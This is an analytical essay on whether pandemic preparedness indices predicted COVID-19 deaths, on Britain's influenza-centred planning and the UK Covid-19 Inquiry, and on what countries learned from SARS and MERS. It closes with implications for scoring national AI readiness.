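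These figures hold only if trust itself prevents infections, which the study can't show. Low trust in other people is closely correlated with inequality and corruption, so any of the three could be the cause. The infection numbers are also estimates, ranging from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, and about 61% of the variation between countries remained unexplained. Even so, trust deserves attention here because the JEE does not rate it and a government can't build much of it during an emergency. Trust could also result partly from competence, if people trust governments that have handled things well before.

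### Correcting the death counts

Preparedness includes having the tests to find COVID-19 deaths and working registries to record them. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. Comparing reported deaths therefore makes countries that count well look worse. Lee and colleagues point out that the United States scored 82% in the 2016 JEE results and Bangladesh 46%, yet the United States had four times as many reported deaths per million. Some of that gap is real, but some surely reflects differences in counting and in the ages of the two populations.

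In the 2024 paper, the researchers correct for each problem in turn and show how the result changes. The table gives the change in deaths associated with a 10% higher score, 300 days after a country's first case and adjusted for national income.

| Measure of deaths | 10% higher GHS Index score | 10% higher JEE score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 9% more | 6% more |
| Estimated total deaths | 1% fewer | 8% fewer |
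| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 10% fewer | 15% fewer |

Correcting for undercounting removes the paradox for the index, and correcting for age reverses it. The estimates are rough, and the 10% figure for the index is not quite statistically distinguishable from zero.

The same lead author's 2023 paper had already found this reversal in 183 countries. It corrects for age by estimating how many people would have died in a country if each age group had died at the American rate for that group, then dividing the country's actual excess deaths by that number. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the American rate was 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 20 per 1,000 people over 65. A young country of a million people, 5% of them over 65, would expect 950 deaths among the young and 1,000 among the old, or 1,950 in total. An old country of the same size, with 20% over 65, would expect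 4,800. If both had 3,000 excess deaths, their ratios would be 1.5 and 0.6, so the old country did much better given the age of its population.

Before this correction, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so higher scores went with lower death ratios. This link is moderate at best, as the score accounts for only about 15% of the differences in death ratios between countries. The index's risk environment category had a stronger correlation than the whole index, at −0.59. So did one component of that category, government effectiveness, which is a general measure of how well a state makes and carries out policy, at −0.60.

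These results depend heavily on whose death estimates the researchers use. The −0.39 is based on estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the 2023 analysis with estimates from the WHO and from *The Economist*, the link between the index and deaths disappeared. Only the risk environment was still linked to deaths. The sources disagree most about countries with index scores below 40, where the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models, and the test compares index scores with modelled deaths.

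The 2023 paper defends the institute's figures by arguing that the other two datasets rely more on reported deaths, which are far too low in poor countries. A study of bodies in Zambia, for instance, found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. This is a good reason to distrust reported deaths, but it doesn't show that the institute's corrections are right. The paper says that its analysis "confirms" the expected benefit of preparedness, which seems too strong for a result that disappears with two of the three available datasets.

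Bollyky and colleagues also used the institute's estimates and found no link, so the choice of dataset can't fully explain the disagreement. They analyzed infections separately from deaths among the infected, adjusted for more national characteristics, and covered a slightly shorter period. Both approaches are defensible, and a link that appears under only one of them is probably weak.

Lee and colleagues found further evidence in the JEE's favour. Across 96 countries, higher JEE scores were associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia and much better coverage of the second measles vaccine dose, but not with fewer reported COVID-19 deaths. Undercounting affects their COVID-19 figures, but the pattern would also make sense if the JEE measured how well a health service does its ordinary work and emergencies required other things too, such as quick decisions by politicians.

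### Islands and rich countries

Some countries did well because of factors the index barely measures. Iceland scored 46.3 in 2019 and New Zealand 54.0, far below the United States, but Ledesma and colleagues found that both, along with Australia, had some of the lowest age-adjusted death ratios. All three are islands, which can close their borders more easily than other countries. The index predicts age-adjusted deaths moderately well among mainland countries and not at all among islands.

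Mixing the two groups may therefore have hidden some of the index's value. But it is a weak defence of the index to say that it works except where one simple measure mattered more than everything it counts. Geography didn't determine the outcome either, since Britain is also an island.

Rich countries can afford laboratories and emergency plans, which raise their preparedness scores. They can also afford good hospitals, vaccines and sick pay, which may reduce deaths whether or not a country has a plan. Wealth could therefore confound the comparison, making the scores look useful even if the preparations they measure saved no lives.

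In a hypothetical example, three rich countries score 55, 60 and 65 on preparedness and each have 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people. Three poorer countries score 35, 40 and 45 and each have 200. A line fitted to all six shows about four fewer deaths per 100,000 for every extra point, but within each group, countries with higher scores have no fewer deaths. The scores therefore don't help predict deaths once we know which countries are rich, and the overall trend is not strong evidence that preparedness works.

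Richer countries did tend to have fewer excess deaths in the pandemic. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, compared 32 countries with good death records from 2020 to 2022 and found a rank correlation of −0.69 between national income per person and age-adjusted excess mortality. In Madden's data, adjusting for age made a large difference for a few countries but hardly changed the overall order. The adjustment is essential for comparing Japan with Zambia, but it matters much less among mostly rich countries. Age therefore does little to explain the poor result of the United States, whose age-adjusted death ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries in the 2023 paper.

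*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) is the most direct test of confounding. It covers 59 countries with unbroken monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which avoids most of the guesswork about poor countries, and measures excess mortality against each country's own pre-pandemic trend. Across all 59 countries, higher GHS Index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was negligible from 2022 onwards. The link weakened further when the team separated advanced from emerging economies, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group.

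Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the preparedness index and emerging ones 47.4, so a country's score partly indicated which group it belonged to. The researchers concluded that the index may work better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor among similar countries.

Preparedness may still have made a difference. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few countries in each, with a narrower range of scores, so the analysis could easily miss a modest real effect. Ledesma and colleagues also split their countries by income in the 2024 paper. In all four income groups, a 10% higher score was associated with 9% to 22% fewer age-adjusted deaths, but they could not rule out no effect in any group. Together, the two studies are consistent with a small benefit that the data are too limited to measure.

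For 2021, Jang and colleagues put all six categories into one model, along with whether each economy was advanced or emerging. Only early detection and the risk environment were significantly associated with lower mortality, and the health system score contributed little. The categories overlap a good deal, so this ranking is approximate, but the 2023 paper also linked the risk environment to lower mortality with every set of death estimates it used. Early detection corresponds to noticing a crisis, and the risk environment mostly reflects how well a country is governed in general.

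### Was the index a forecast?

The second edition of the GHS Index came out in 2021, during the pandemic. Its compilers had revised the list of indicators, and the top score fell from 83.5 to 75.9. If they made those revisions in response to the pandemic, a good match between the 2021 scores and COVID-19 deaths would partly reflect hindsight rather than prediction. Both papers led by Ledesma and the 59-country study use the 2021 edition for their main results.

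Ledesma and colleagues reran the 2023 analysis with the 2019 edition and got nearly identical results, so their finding also applies to scores that existed before the pandemic. However, Bollyky and colleagues, who used the 2019 edition from the start, found no link.

Three of the 2023 paper's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which produces the index, and two of the eight, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, wrote the index's 2021 report. The paper declares no competing interests, which is hard to understand when it concludes that the authors' own product works. To their credit, they published the analyses with WHO and *Economist* figures that undercut the conclusion, and all the data are public. A separate team in South Korea and the United States did the 59-country study, which also found the link for 2020 and 2021 before it divided the countries by wealth, so the reversal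 of the early paradox doesn't rest only on people with a stake in the index.

### What this means for scores of AI readiness

Several organisations, including the consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund, now score countries' readiness for AI. These scores mostly measure how well a country can adopt AI and benefit from it, not how well it could cope with a dangerous system. A country could have fast networks, skilled workers and a national AI strategy but no official with the power to shut a system down.

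No one can yet test an AI readiness score the way researchers tested the GHS Index against COVID-19 deaths. AI has not caused an emergency that struck most countries at about the same time and left a toll that statisticians could count in each of them. Until then, a high readiness score shows at best that a country has things in place that ought to help. The GHS Index was also a careful measure of things that ought to help, and it took a pandemic and several years of argument to find out that it predicted deaths weakly, if at all.

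Testing an AI readiness score against counts of reported AI incidents would probably repeat the mistake made in 2020 with reported COVID-19 deaths. A government that required companies to report accidents, and had staff to investigate them, would record more accidents than one that did neither, so the better-prepared country would look worse. Anyone testing the score would also need to check that it predicts outcomes better than national income does, because rich countries will tend to score highly on nearly any such measure.

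In the pandemic studies, general measures of government quality predicted COVID-19 deaths better than the specialised index that contained them. An ordinary rating of government effectiveness might therefore forecast which governments will cope with AI about as well as a specialised AI score. But the link with deaths was an average over 183 countries, and individual countries could differ a lot from it, as the United States did.

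## Britain's influenza plan and the COVID-19 pandemic

Britain's second place in the 2019 GHS Index was consistent with how seriously its officials took pandemics. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, they described an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Matt Hancock read this in his first briefing as health secretary in July 2018. The briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and the deaths in a bad case at 750,000. A 3% annual chance means a chance of about 26% over a decade, so ministers had no reason to think a pandemic was unlikely to concern them.

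The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Officials had ranked the danger of a pandemic correctly but had planned only for influenza.

### Two scenarios with a gap between them

A unit of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, produced a classified assessment of national risks and, from 2008, a public version called the National Risk Register. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), one member recalled the unit's director saying that governments across the world regarded the assessment as a gold standard.

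For each group of risks, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. Other departments and local services then planned for that scenario. Officials wrote two scenarios for infectious disease, one for an influenza pandemic and one for an outbreak of some other new disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives the number of deaths they assumed in each.

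| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, more than 225,000 people in Britain had died with COVID-19. That was a little over a quarter of the deaths in the 2019 scenario for influenza, and more than 1,100 times the deaths in the scenario for another new disease. Officials had based the new-disease scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which killed nobody in Britain. Their expert advisers had called another outbreak of that kind probable, but said they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further.

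Officials also made opposite assumptions in the two scenarios about what a government could do. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because the effects were hard to predict, and they wrote in their pandemic strategy that containing a new influenza virus would almost certainly be impossible. In the other scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Neither scenario therefore justified building mass testing and tracing, which seemed useless against influenza and unnecessary against the other disease.

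Part of the problem was that COVID-19 spread without symptoms. The inquiry's table of past outbreaks lists widespread infection without symptoms for COVID-19 and for every influenza pandemic since 1918, but not for SARS. Health workers could stop SARS by finding people who were ill and tracing their contacts, even without a rapid test. To do the same with COVID-19, they also had to find infected people who felt well, which required mass testing. Neither scenario covered a disease that spread without symptoms but that a government could still slow down.

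Public Health England, the disease control agency, therefore planned to test and trace a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease, and called that "large scale". England's specialist centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds in total. A programme to write emergency plans and provide quarantine facilities for the main ports was approved only in November 2019 and was unfinished when the virus arrived.

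The risk assessments were falsely reassuring even about the smaller scenario. Between 2008 and 2019, they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked the government for this plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

### A strategy for coping with deaths

Britain had one pandemic strategy, which the health department published in 2011 and did not update before COVID-19. Its planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which comes to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. They aimed for the country to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Healthy people would live normally as far as possible, and the government would use legal restrictions only as a last resort.

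Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that planning to cope with a pandemic rather than stop it was a "flawed doctrine" that did more damage than planning for the wrong virus. He had an interest in saying so, having been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, but he was probably right. A government that had seriously tried to stop influenza would have needed laboratories, contact tracers and border plans, which would also have been useful against a coronavirus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He accepted that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but said that a government also needs a plan for when everything else fails.

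Officials had some good reasons for focusing on influenza. It was the biggest predictable threat, and it still is. Experts throughout the Western world gave the same advice. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on the scale of COVID-19, and the inquiry agreed. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit from 2016 to 2020, said the unit lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios.

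That explains why the number of scenarios was limited, but not why there were only two. Two severe coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002, and one of the expert witnesses called a coronavirus pandemic before 2020 a "reasonable bet". Some of the preparation would have been cheap. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic began, compared with its estimated spending of more than £376 billion because of COVID-19.

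The 2009 swine flu pandemic had also reassured people, because it turned out to be mild in Britain, with 457 official deaths. The 2011 strategy came out of a review of the pandemic by Deirdre Hine, who warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. Even so, the inquiry thinks the experience lulled governments into a false sense of security. This warning shot seems to have left Britain more confident in a plan that nobody had properly tested.

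Ministers abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived. They had no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown or what it should achieve, so they had to work out the most drastic policy of the pandemic during the emergency.

### What happened after Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from national and local government, the health service and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that was causing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants acted out four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and recorded 22 detailed lessons.

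According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning that conclusion. But they agreed on three useful steps. Officials would consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. The board that officials then set up to improve readiness left all three out of its work plan. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

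Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took much of the staff time. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office unit paused everything except those preparations and a few essential activities. Brexit can't be the whole explanation, because the pandemic work was already late. An official analysis that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released matches each of the 22 lessons to planning work, some of it the normal business of the organisations involved, but work on 14 of them was still unfinished in June 2020.

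Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that the Brexit work had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. These measures probably helped, but that was luck, since the Brexit work was not intended to prepare for a pandemic.

Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus. Acting on all 22 of its lessons would have helped hospitals, care homes and mortuaries, but would not have produced mass testing. The common view that Cygnus would have saved Britain if ministers had listened is therefore only partly right.

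Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise eight months earlier, was more relevant. Officials simulated an outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases and discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They listed 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody took responsibility for any of them. The department never completed the briefing or the quarantine planning, and the body that represents English local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

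### A crisis committee built for short emergencies

The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, examined the decisions of the UK's four governments. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) summarises their response as often "too little, too late". The inquiry accepts that the lockdowns saved lives but blames the governments for letting them become unavoidable. Civil Service World reported that acting sooner could have saved more than 20,000 lives. That number depends on an estimate of what would have happened with earlier action, so it is much less certain than the finding that ministers acted too late.

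Mark Sedwill, Britain's most senior civil servant in early 2020, said the government was slow to act because it concentrated too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. If he was right, the government carried the risk register's focus on likelihood into the emergency, and used up the time it had to prevent the worst case by waiting to find out whether it would happen.

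COBR, the committee that brings ministers and officials together quickly in an emergency, was also a poor fit for the pandemic. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised Boris Johnson, then prime minister, for not chairing the committee on COVID-19 until March 2020, but also found that COBR was not well suited to an emergency as long as a pandemic. The inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends that governments start with COBR and set out in advance how they will move to a different structure. It gives little detail about that structure, so ministers still have to work out the hardest part of the design.

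In a study for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin, Hester Kan and Maximillian Fink compared Britain with Italy, Germany, Australia and Singapore in the first half of 2020. They called the pandemic a "long emergency", meaning one in which the crisis and the response both keep changing. They found that readiness depended less on specific crisis plans than on the general condition of the state, including how well central and local government already worked together. This fits the finding that general measures of government quality predicted COVID-19 deaths better than the GHS Index did. Five countries are too few to prove this, but a plan is clearly of little use if the organisations carrying it out can barely manage their ordinary work.

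Britain's health service had often run at full capacity in winter for more than a decade before 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its third report (March 2026) that health care had come close to collapse during the pandemic and had "coped, but only just".

### What Britain has changed since

The inquiry's first report made ten recommendations, and the government's record on them is uneven. It has done best on exercises and strategy. According to *National Resilience* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Britain held a pandemic exercise called Pegasus and then published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. The influenza strategy was more than 14 years old by then.

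The risk assessment has also improved. Officials added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022, before the inquiry reported, and in January 2025 ministers accepted its call for a better approach, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) said it still had to go further. The inquiry also recommended that each government report to its legislature on its readiness at least every three years, and the UK Government (2025) had marked this recommendation as closed by then.

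The government has been less willing to give up control. The inquiry wanted to abolish the system in which one "lead" department takes charge of each kind of emergency, because a pandemic affects every part of government. The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 kept lead departments. As a partial remedy, the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* describes new internal plans that set thresholds at which the Cabinet Office would take over. This could work, but only if somebody notices that a threshold has been reached, and failure to notice was one of the problems in 2020.

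The inquiry also asked for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. Ministers chose to convene panels of outside experts, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026). Panels can give good advice, but a later government could stop convening them without changing any law.

The inquiry wanted a report published within three months of every exercise. The government said it would aim for this but that a report on one of the largest exercises might take up to 12 months, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

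The UK government responded to the second report in March 2026, saying it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations. Anyone can follow progress on a public dashboard, which the Cabinet Office redesigned for an update in November 2026 (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations*, 2025). This is more open than anything that followed Cygnus, whose report many care providers and councils did not see at the time. However, officials also tracked progress on the Cygnus lessons in a table, and the work was still not finished.

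The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was harsher in *Are we ready?*, also in November 2026. It called British emergency plans "out of date, underfunded and untested", as The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reported. The committee thought Britain might be ready for mass flooding or a fuel shortage, but not for several emergencies at once or one that sets off another. One of its worries was the closure of Britain's last antibiotics factory in 2025, five years after a pandemic had shown the danger of depending on imports.

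The peers wanted a coherent strategy within six months, a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a senior chief resilience officer, and a legal duty on public and private organisations to test themselves routinely (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). In December 2021, an earlier Lords committee had asked for a very similar post, a government chief risk officer with an office for preparedness (Professional Security, *Pandemic risk report*). The government created a head of resilience in 2022, but the inquiry dismissed the post as part of an existing job under a new title.

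Ministers dispute some of this. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the committee that a minister for resilience alone would make little sense, because risks are increasingly connected and her job already covers resilience, terrorism and crime. The Cabinet Office pointed to more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security and a large home defence exercise in 2027, according to London Loves Business' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Britain may well be readier for another pandemic than it was in 2019 and still have poor plans for a cyberattack that cuts off power, water and food deliveries.

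### Why slow-building dangers drop out of the assessment

How Britain chose which risks to assess matters for AI. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over the next five years, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In 2019 they left out any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. The two rules are nearly the same for a danger that is equally likely every year, since 1 in 20,000 over five years is about 1 in 100,000 a year, but they differ a lot for a danger that is growing.

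Suppose AI could not cause a national emergency for the next three years, but after that had a 5% chance of causing one each year. This risk would easily qualify under the 2016 rule, but the 2019 rule would exclude it because its chance over the next two years is zero. It would enter the assessment only when it was a year or two away, so a government that needed five years to pass laws and train staff would start too late.

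Before 2019, a separate assessment of national security risks looked 20 years ahead, but officials merged it into the new main assessment. They later set up another process for long-term risks, and in its 2025 update the government still described the main assessment as covering "acute" risks. Departments write their emergency plans for the risks in the main assessment, so a danger that appears only in the long-term process may be analysed but have no emergency plan.

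The likelihood cut-off is also hard to apply to AI, because officials could get 3% for influenza by counting past pandemics, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment for the government in 2021, advised officials not to set priorities mainly by likelihood. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes preparing for consequences that many risks share, whatever the cause, which is close to capability-based planning. Stockpiles and repair crews would be useful after a blackout caused by an AI system, but they would not enable anyone to shut the system down.

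### Britain on the five tasks

Britain carried out its pandemic response better than its preparations suggest. It had to build mass testing from nothing, but scientists quickly set up an internationally admired national infection survey, and in December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to begin mass vaccination. Coordination was weaker. Only 8 of 42 local emergency forums had taken part in the Cygnus exercise, and the governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on London to lead.

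| Task | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Mixed | Ranked a pandemic first for years, but overlooked a large coronavirus outbreak and underestimated the real one |
| Deciding | Poor | Had no plan for legal restrictions and imposed them late |
| Delivering | Mixed | Slow to test and trace, fast on research and vaccines |
| Coordinating | Poor | Left many councils and care providers out of planning, and had no structure for a long crisis |
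| Learning | Poor before 2020, mixed since | Left most Cygnus lessons unfinished, then replaced the strategy and held a new exercise |

The score for learning since 2020 is the least certain, because Britain has not faced another pandemic. Evidence like the new strategy and the Pegasus exercise also made Britain look well prepared in 2019. A better test is whether officials finish the work that Pegasus showed was necessary, even when another crisis needs the same staff. Such a crisis will probably come soon, since the inquiry heard that at least 32 emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities since 2009.

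## What South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and China learned from SARS and MERS

SARS or MERS spread through hospitals in South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and mainland China, and each government then reformed its public health system. British officials knew the diseases mostly from studying other countries' outbreaks. People who put their hopes in warning shots expect a smaller crisis like SARS or MERS to teach institutions how to handle a larger one. COVID-19 tested that idea in the four places that had made reforms.

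### South Korea's reforms after MERS

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman came home from Bahrain with MERS and visited three hospitals before anyone recognised it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Five patients infected 153 of the others, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022). *Infectious disease-related laws* recounts that MERS wasn't on South Korea's legal list of infectious diseases when it arrived, and that state auditors later found officials had started their investigation late and ended it too early. The national disease agency ran every test itself until 30 May. When hospitals and private laboratories began testing too, they had to use research products because regulators had not approved any test kit.

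South Korea's disease agency had already set up a crisis division in 2007, after the WHO responded to SARS by urging every country to plan for pandemics. South Korea had seen very few SARS cases, though, and the new division did not prevent the failures during the 2015 MERS outbreak.

After MERS, a parliamentary committee in South Korea held nine hearings, and the government gave the disease control agency more powers and an emergency centre staffed around the clock by epidemiologists. The centre regularly simulates outbreaks, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*. Two legal changes mattered most in 2020. One let regulators authorise unlicensed test kits in an emergency. The other let investigators trace infected people through seven kinds of data, including card payments, phone locations and security cameras, despite a privacy law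 that would normally forbid it.

South Korean officials first used the emergency procedure in 2016, for Zika and MERS kits. They took about 60 days to authorise Zika kits and bring in private laboratories, but only 10 days to do the same for COVID-19, according to Park, Kim and Lee (2025), *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. The Zika and COVID-19 tests worked on the same principle, so officials could reuse the whole procedure.

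South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. Its disease control agency decided to bring in private laboratories when there were only four known cases. It invited manufacturers to submit kits on 28 January and published its own testing method the next day. The first kit was authorised on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had passed a proficiency test and started work, which raised national capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. Laboratories had run 44,768 tests in the whole MERS outbreak, a little over two days' work at the new capacity.

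South Korea's testing capacity was ready just in time. On 18 February officials reported a case connected with a large church in the city of Daegu, and two days later they began testing about 9,000 of its members. Park and colleagues work for the agency they are praising, so their claim that testing kept deaths low needs some caution. But the dates show that South Korea, unlike Britain, built its testing capacity before it needed it.

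South Korea's emergency law covered test kits but not vaccines or drugs, which was a large gap. Kim argues that such laws reflect the crisis that produced them. The American equivalent followed the anthrax letters of 2001, when people who might have been exposed urgently needed medicine, so it covered drugs and vaccines from the start. South Korea had ended its MERS outbreak by finding and isolating patients, so its law covered the tests needed to find them.

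### Taiwan's command centre

In 2003 SARS spread through hospitals in Taiwan, and officials sealed one in Taipei with patients and staff inside. The next year the government set up a National Health Command Center to put the people who direct an epidemic response in one place.

On 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan announced its outbreak, Taiwanese inspectors began boarding flights from the city to check passengers before they got off. The government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January 2020, a day before it confirmed Taiwan's first case. Within about a week, officials had linked health insurance and travel records so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to China.

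Taiwan is the best evidence that governments can retain lessons from a crisis, because nearly 17 years passed between SARS and COVID-19. But it had unusual reasons to stay alert. Many people travel between Taiwan and mainland China, Taiwanese officials tend to distrust Beijing's announcements, and Taiwan is not a member of the WHO, so it could not count on others for a warning.

### Canada noticed the outbreak but underrated it

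*The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) reports that SARS infected 374 people in Toronto and killed 44. An official inquiry and a national advisory committee asked for steady funding, better coordination and stockpiles of protective equipment. Canada created a national public health agency in 2004. It already had the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a team that scans the world's news for signs of outbreaks.

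Critics often say that Canada missed the virus because it let this network decay, and the network had certainly weakened. It issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018 but only one in 2019, after the Public Health Agency of Canada began to require senior managers' approval, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021). The agency's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) shows that the network's staff fell from the equivalent of 15.1 full-time posts in 2009–10 to 10.9 in 2019–20, although its spending did not fall.

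But one of the network's analysts spotted a news report of the Wuhan outbreak at 10:30 pm on 30 December 2019, and on 1 January the agency's president told the health minister's office. The review panel saw no evidence that the network could have caught the outbreak earlier. The analysts never issued a formal alert, which would have reached about 500 foreign subscribers, but other warning systems had picked it up by then.

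Canada's failure came in the following ten weeks. The agency produced five quick risk assessments, using a method that was still on trial and that considered only the situation on the day. The first four rated the risk as low. The agency raised its rating to high on 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases. Its own guidance called for an assessment of whether the disease could become a pandemic, but nobody wrote one. The panel found that the news-scanning team had only weak links to the people who assessed risk.

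Auditors had criticised the way provinces shared disease data with the federal government in 1999, 2002 and 2008. All the provinces had joined a data-sharing agreement by 2016, but governments had not finished the annexes that would specify what data to send. From February to June 2020, the agency received only 4% of case reports within the 24 hours it had requested. Federal and provincial governments had also agreed on a joint response plan in 2017, which they were due to test in a large exercise in 2020.

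Canada's emergency stockpile had known faults too. *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices*, a report by the parliamentary committee that reviews public spending (PACP), describes problems dating back to at least 2010. Officials bought what the budget allowed without estimating what the country would need, and kept some items past their expiry dates. In 2019 they closed a warehouse and threw away two million expired masks, according to Witek and Schwartz.

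Witek and Schwartz describe this as an "atrophy of vigilance", which fits the stockpile well but not data sharing, which auditors had criticised before SARS and Canada never fixed. A government can easily fail to learn a lesson at all, and from the outside this looks much like forgetting it.

Canada appeared well prepared before the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2018, WHO evaluators gave it the highest possible score for disease surveillance and praised its news-scanning network. When the first reports came from Wuhan, the health minister said Canada had learned from past health crises and was ready, according to CTV News.

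### China's reporting system and the first weeks in Wuhan

Chinese officials concealed SARS cases for months. Afterwards, the government built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases to national authorities without waiting for local officials to pass the reports on. It also set up monitoring for pneumonia of unknown cause, which is what doctors in Wuhan saw in December 2019.

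The first public warning came when internal notices from Wuhan's health authority leaked online on 30 December. Police then reprimanded doctors for spreading rumours. China identified the new coronavirus by 7 January, but its officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January, three days before they locked down Wuhan. The city's mayor later said that a local government needed authorisation from above to release such information.

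China had fixed the technical problem that SARS exposed, and its reporting system could carry a warning in hours. But the political problem largely remained, because doctors and local officials still had reasons to avoid sending warnings. This also made the outbreak harder for other countries to notice, because networks that scan the news rely on published reports.

SARS had also changed the international rules on reporting outbreaks. Before 2005, governments had to notify the WHO of only three diseases, and the WHO could act only on official reports. Under the revised rules it can ask a government about unofficial ones, and it asked China about the Wuhan outbreak on 1 January 2020. An independent panel that reviewed the response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, but the WHO did not declare one until 30 January, according to Health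 Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

### Whether earlier outbreaks predicted results

If earlier outbreaks taught governments something, places that had them should have fared better than those that did not. The table gives rounded estimates from *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021), covering the start of the pandemic to dates between March and June 2021. The last six rows show how widely results varied among countries without a serious outbreak of SARS or MERS.

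| Place | Serious earlier outbreak | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS | −30 |
| South Korea | MERS | −10 |
| Singapore | SARS | 0 |
| Hong Kong | SARS | 30 |
| Canada | SARS | 40 |
| New Zealand | None | −40 |
| Norway | None | −30 |
| Australia | None | −10 |
| Japan | None | −10 |
| Britain | None | 160 |
| United States | None | 190 |

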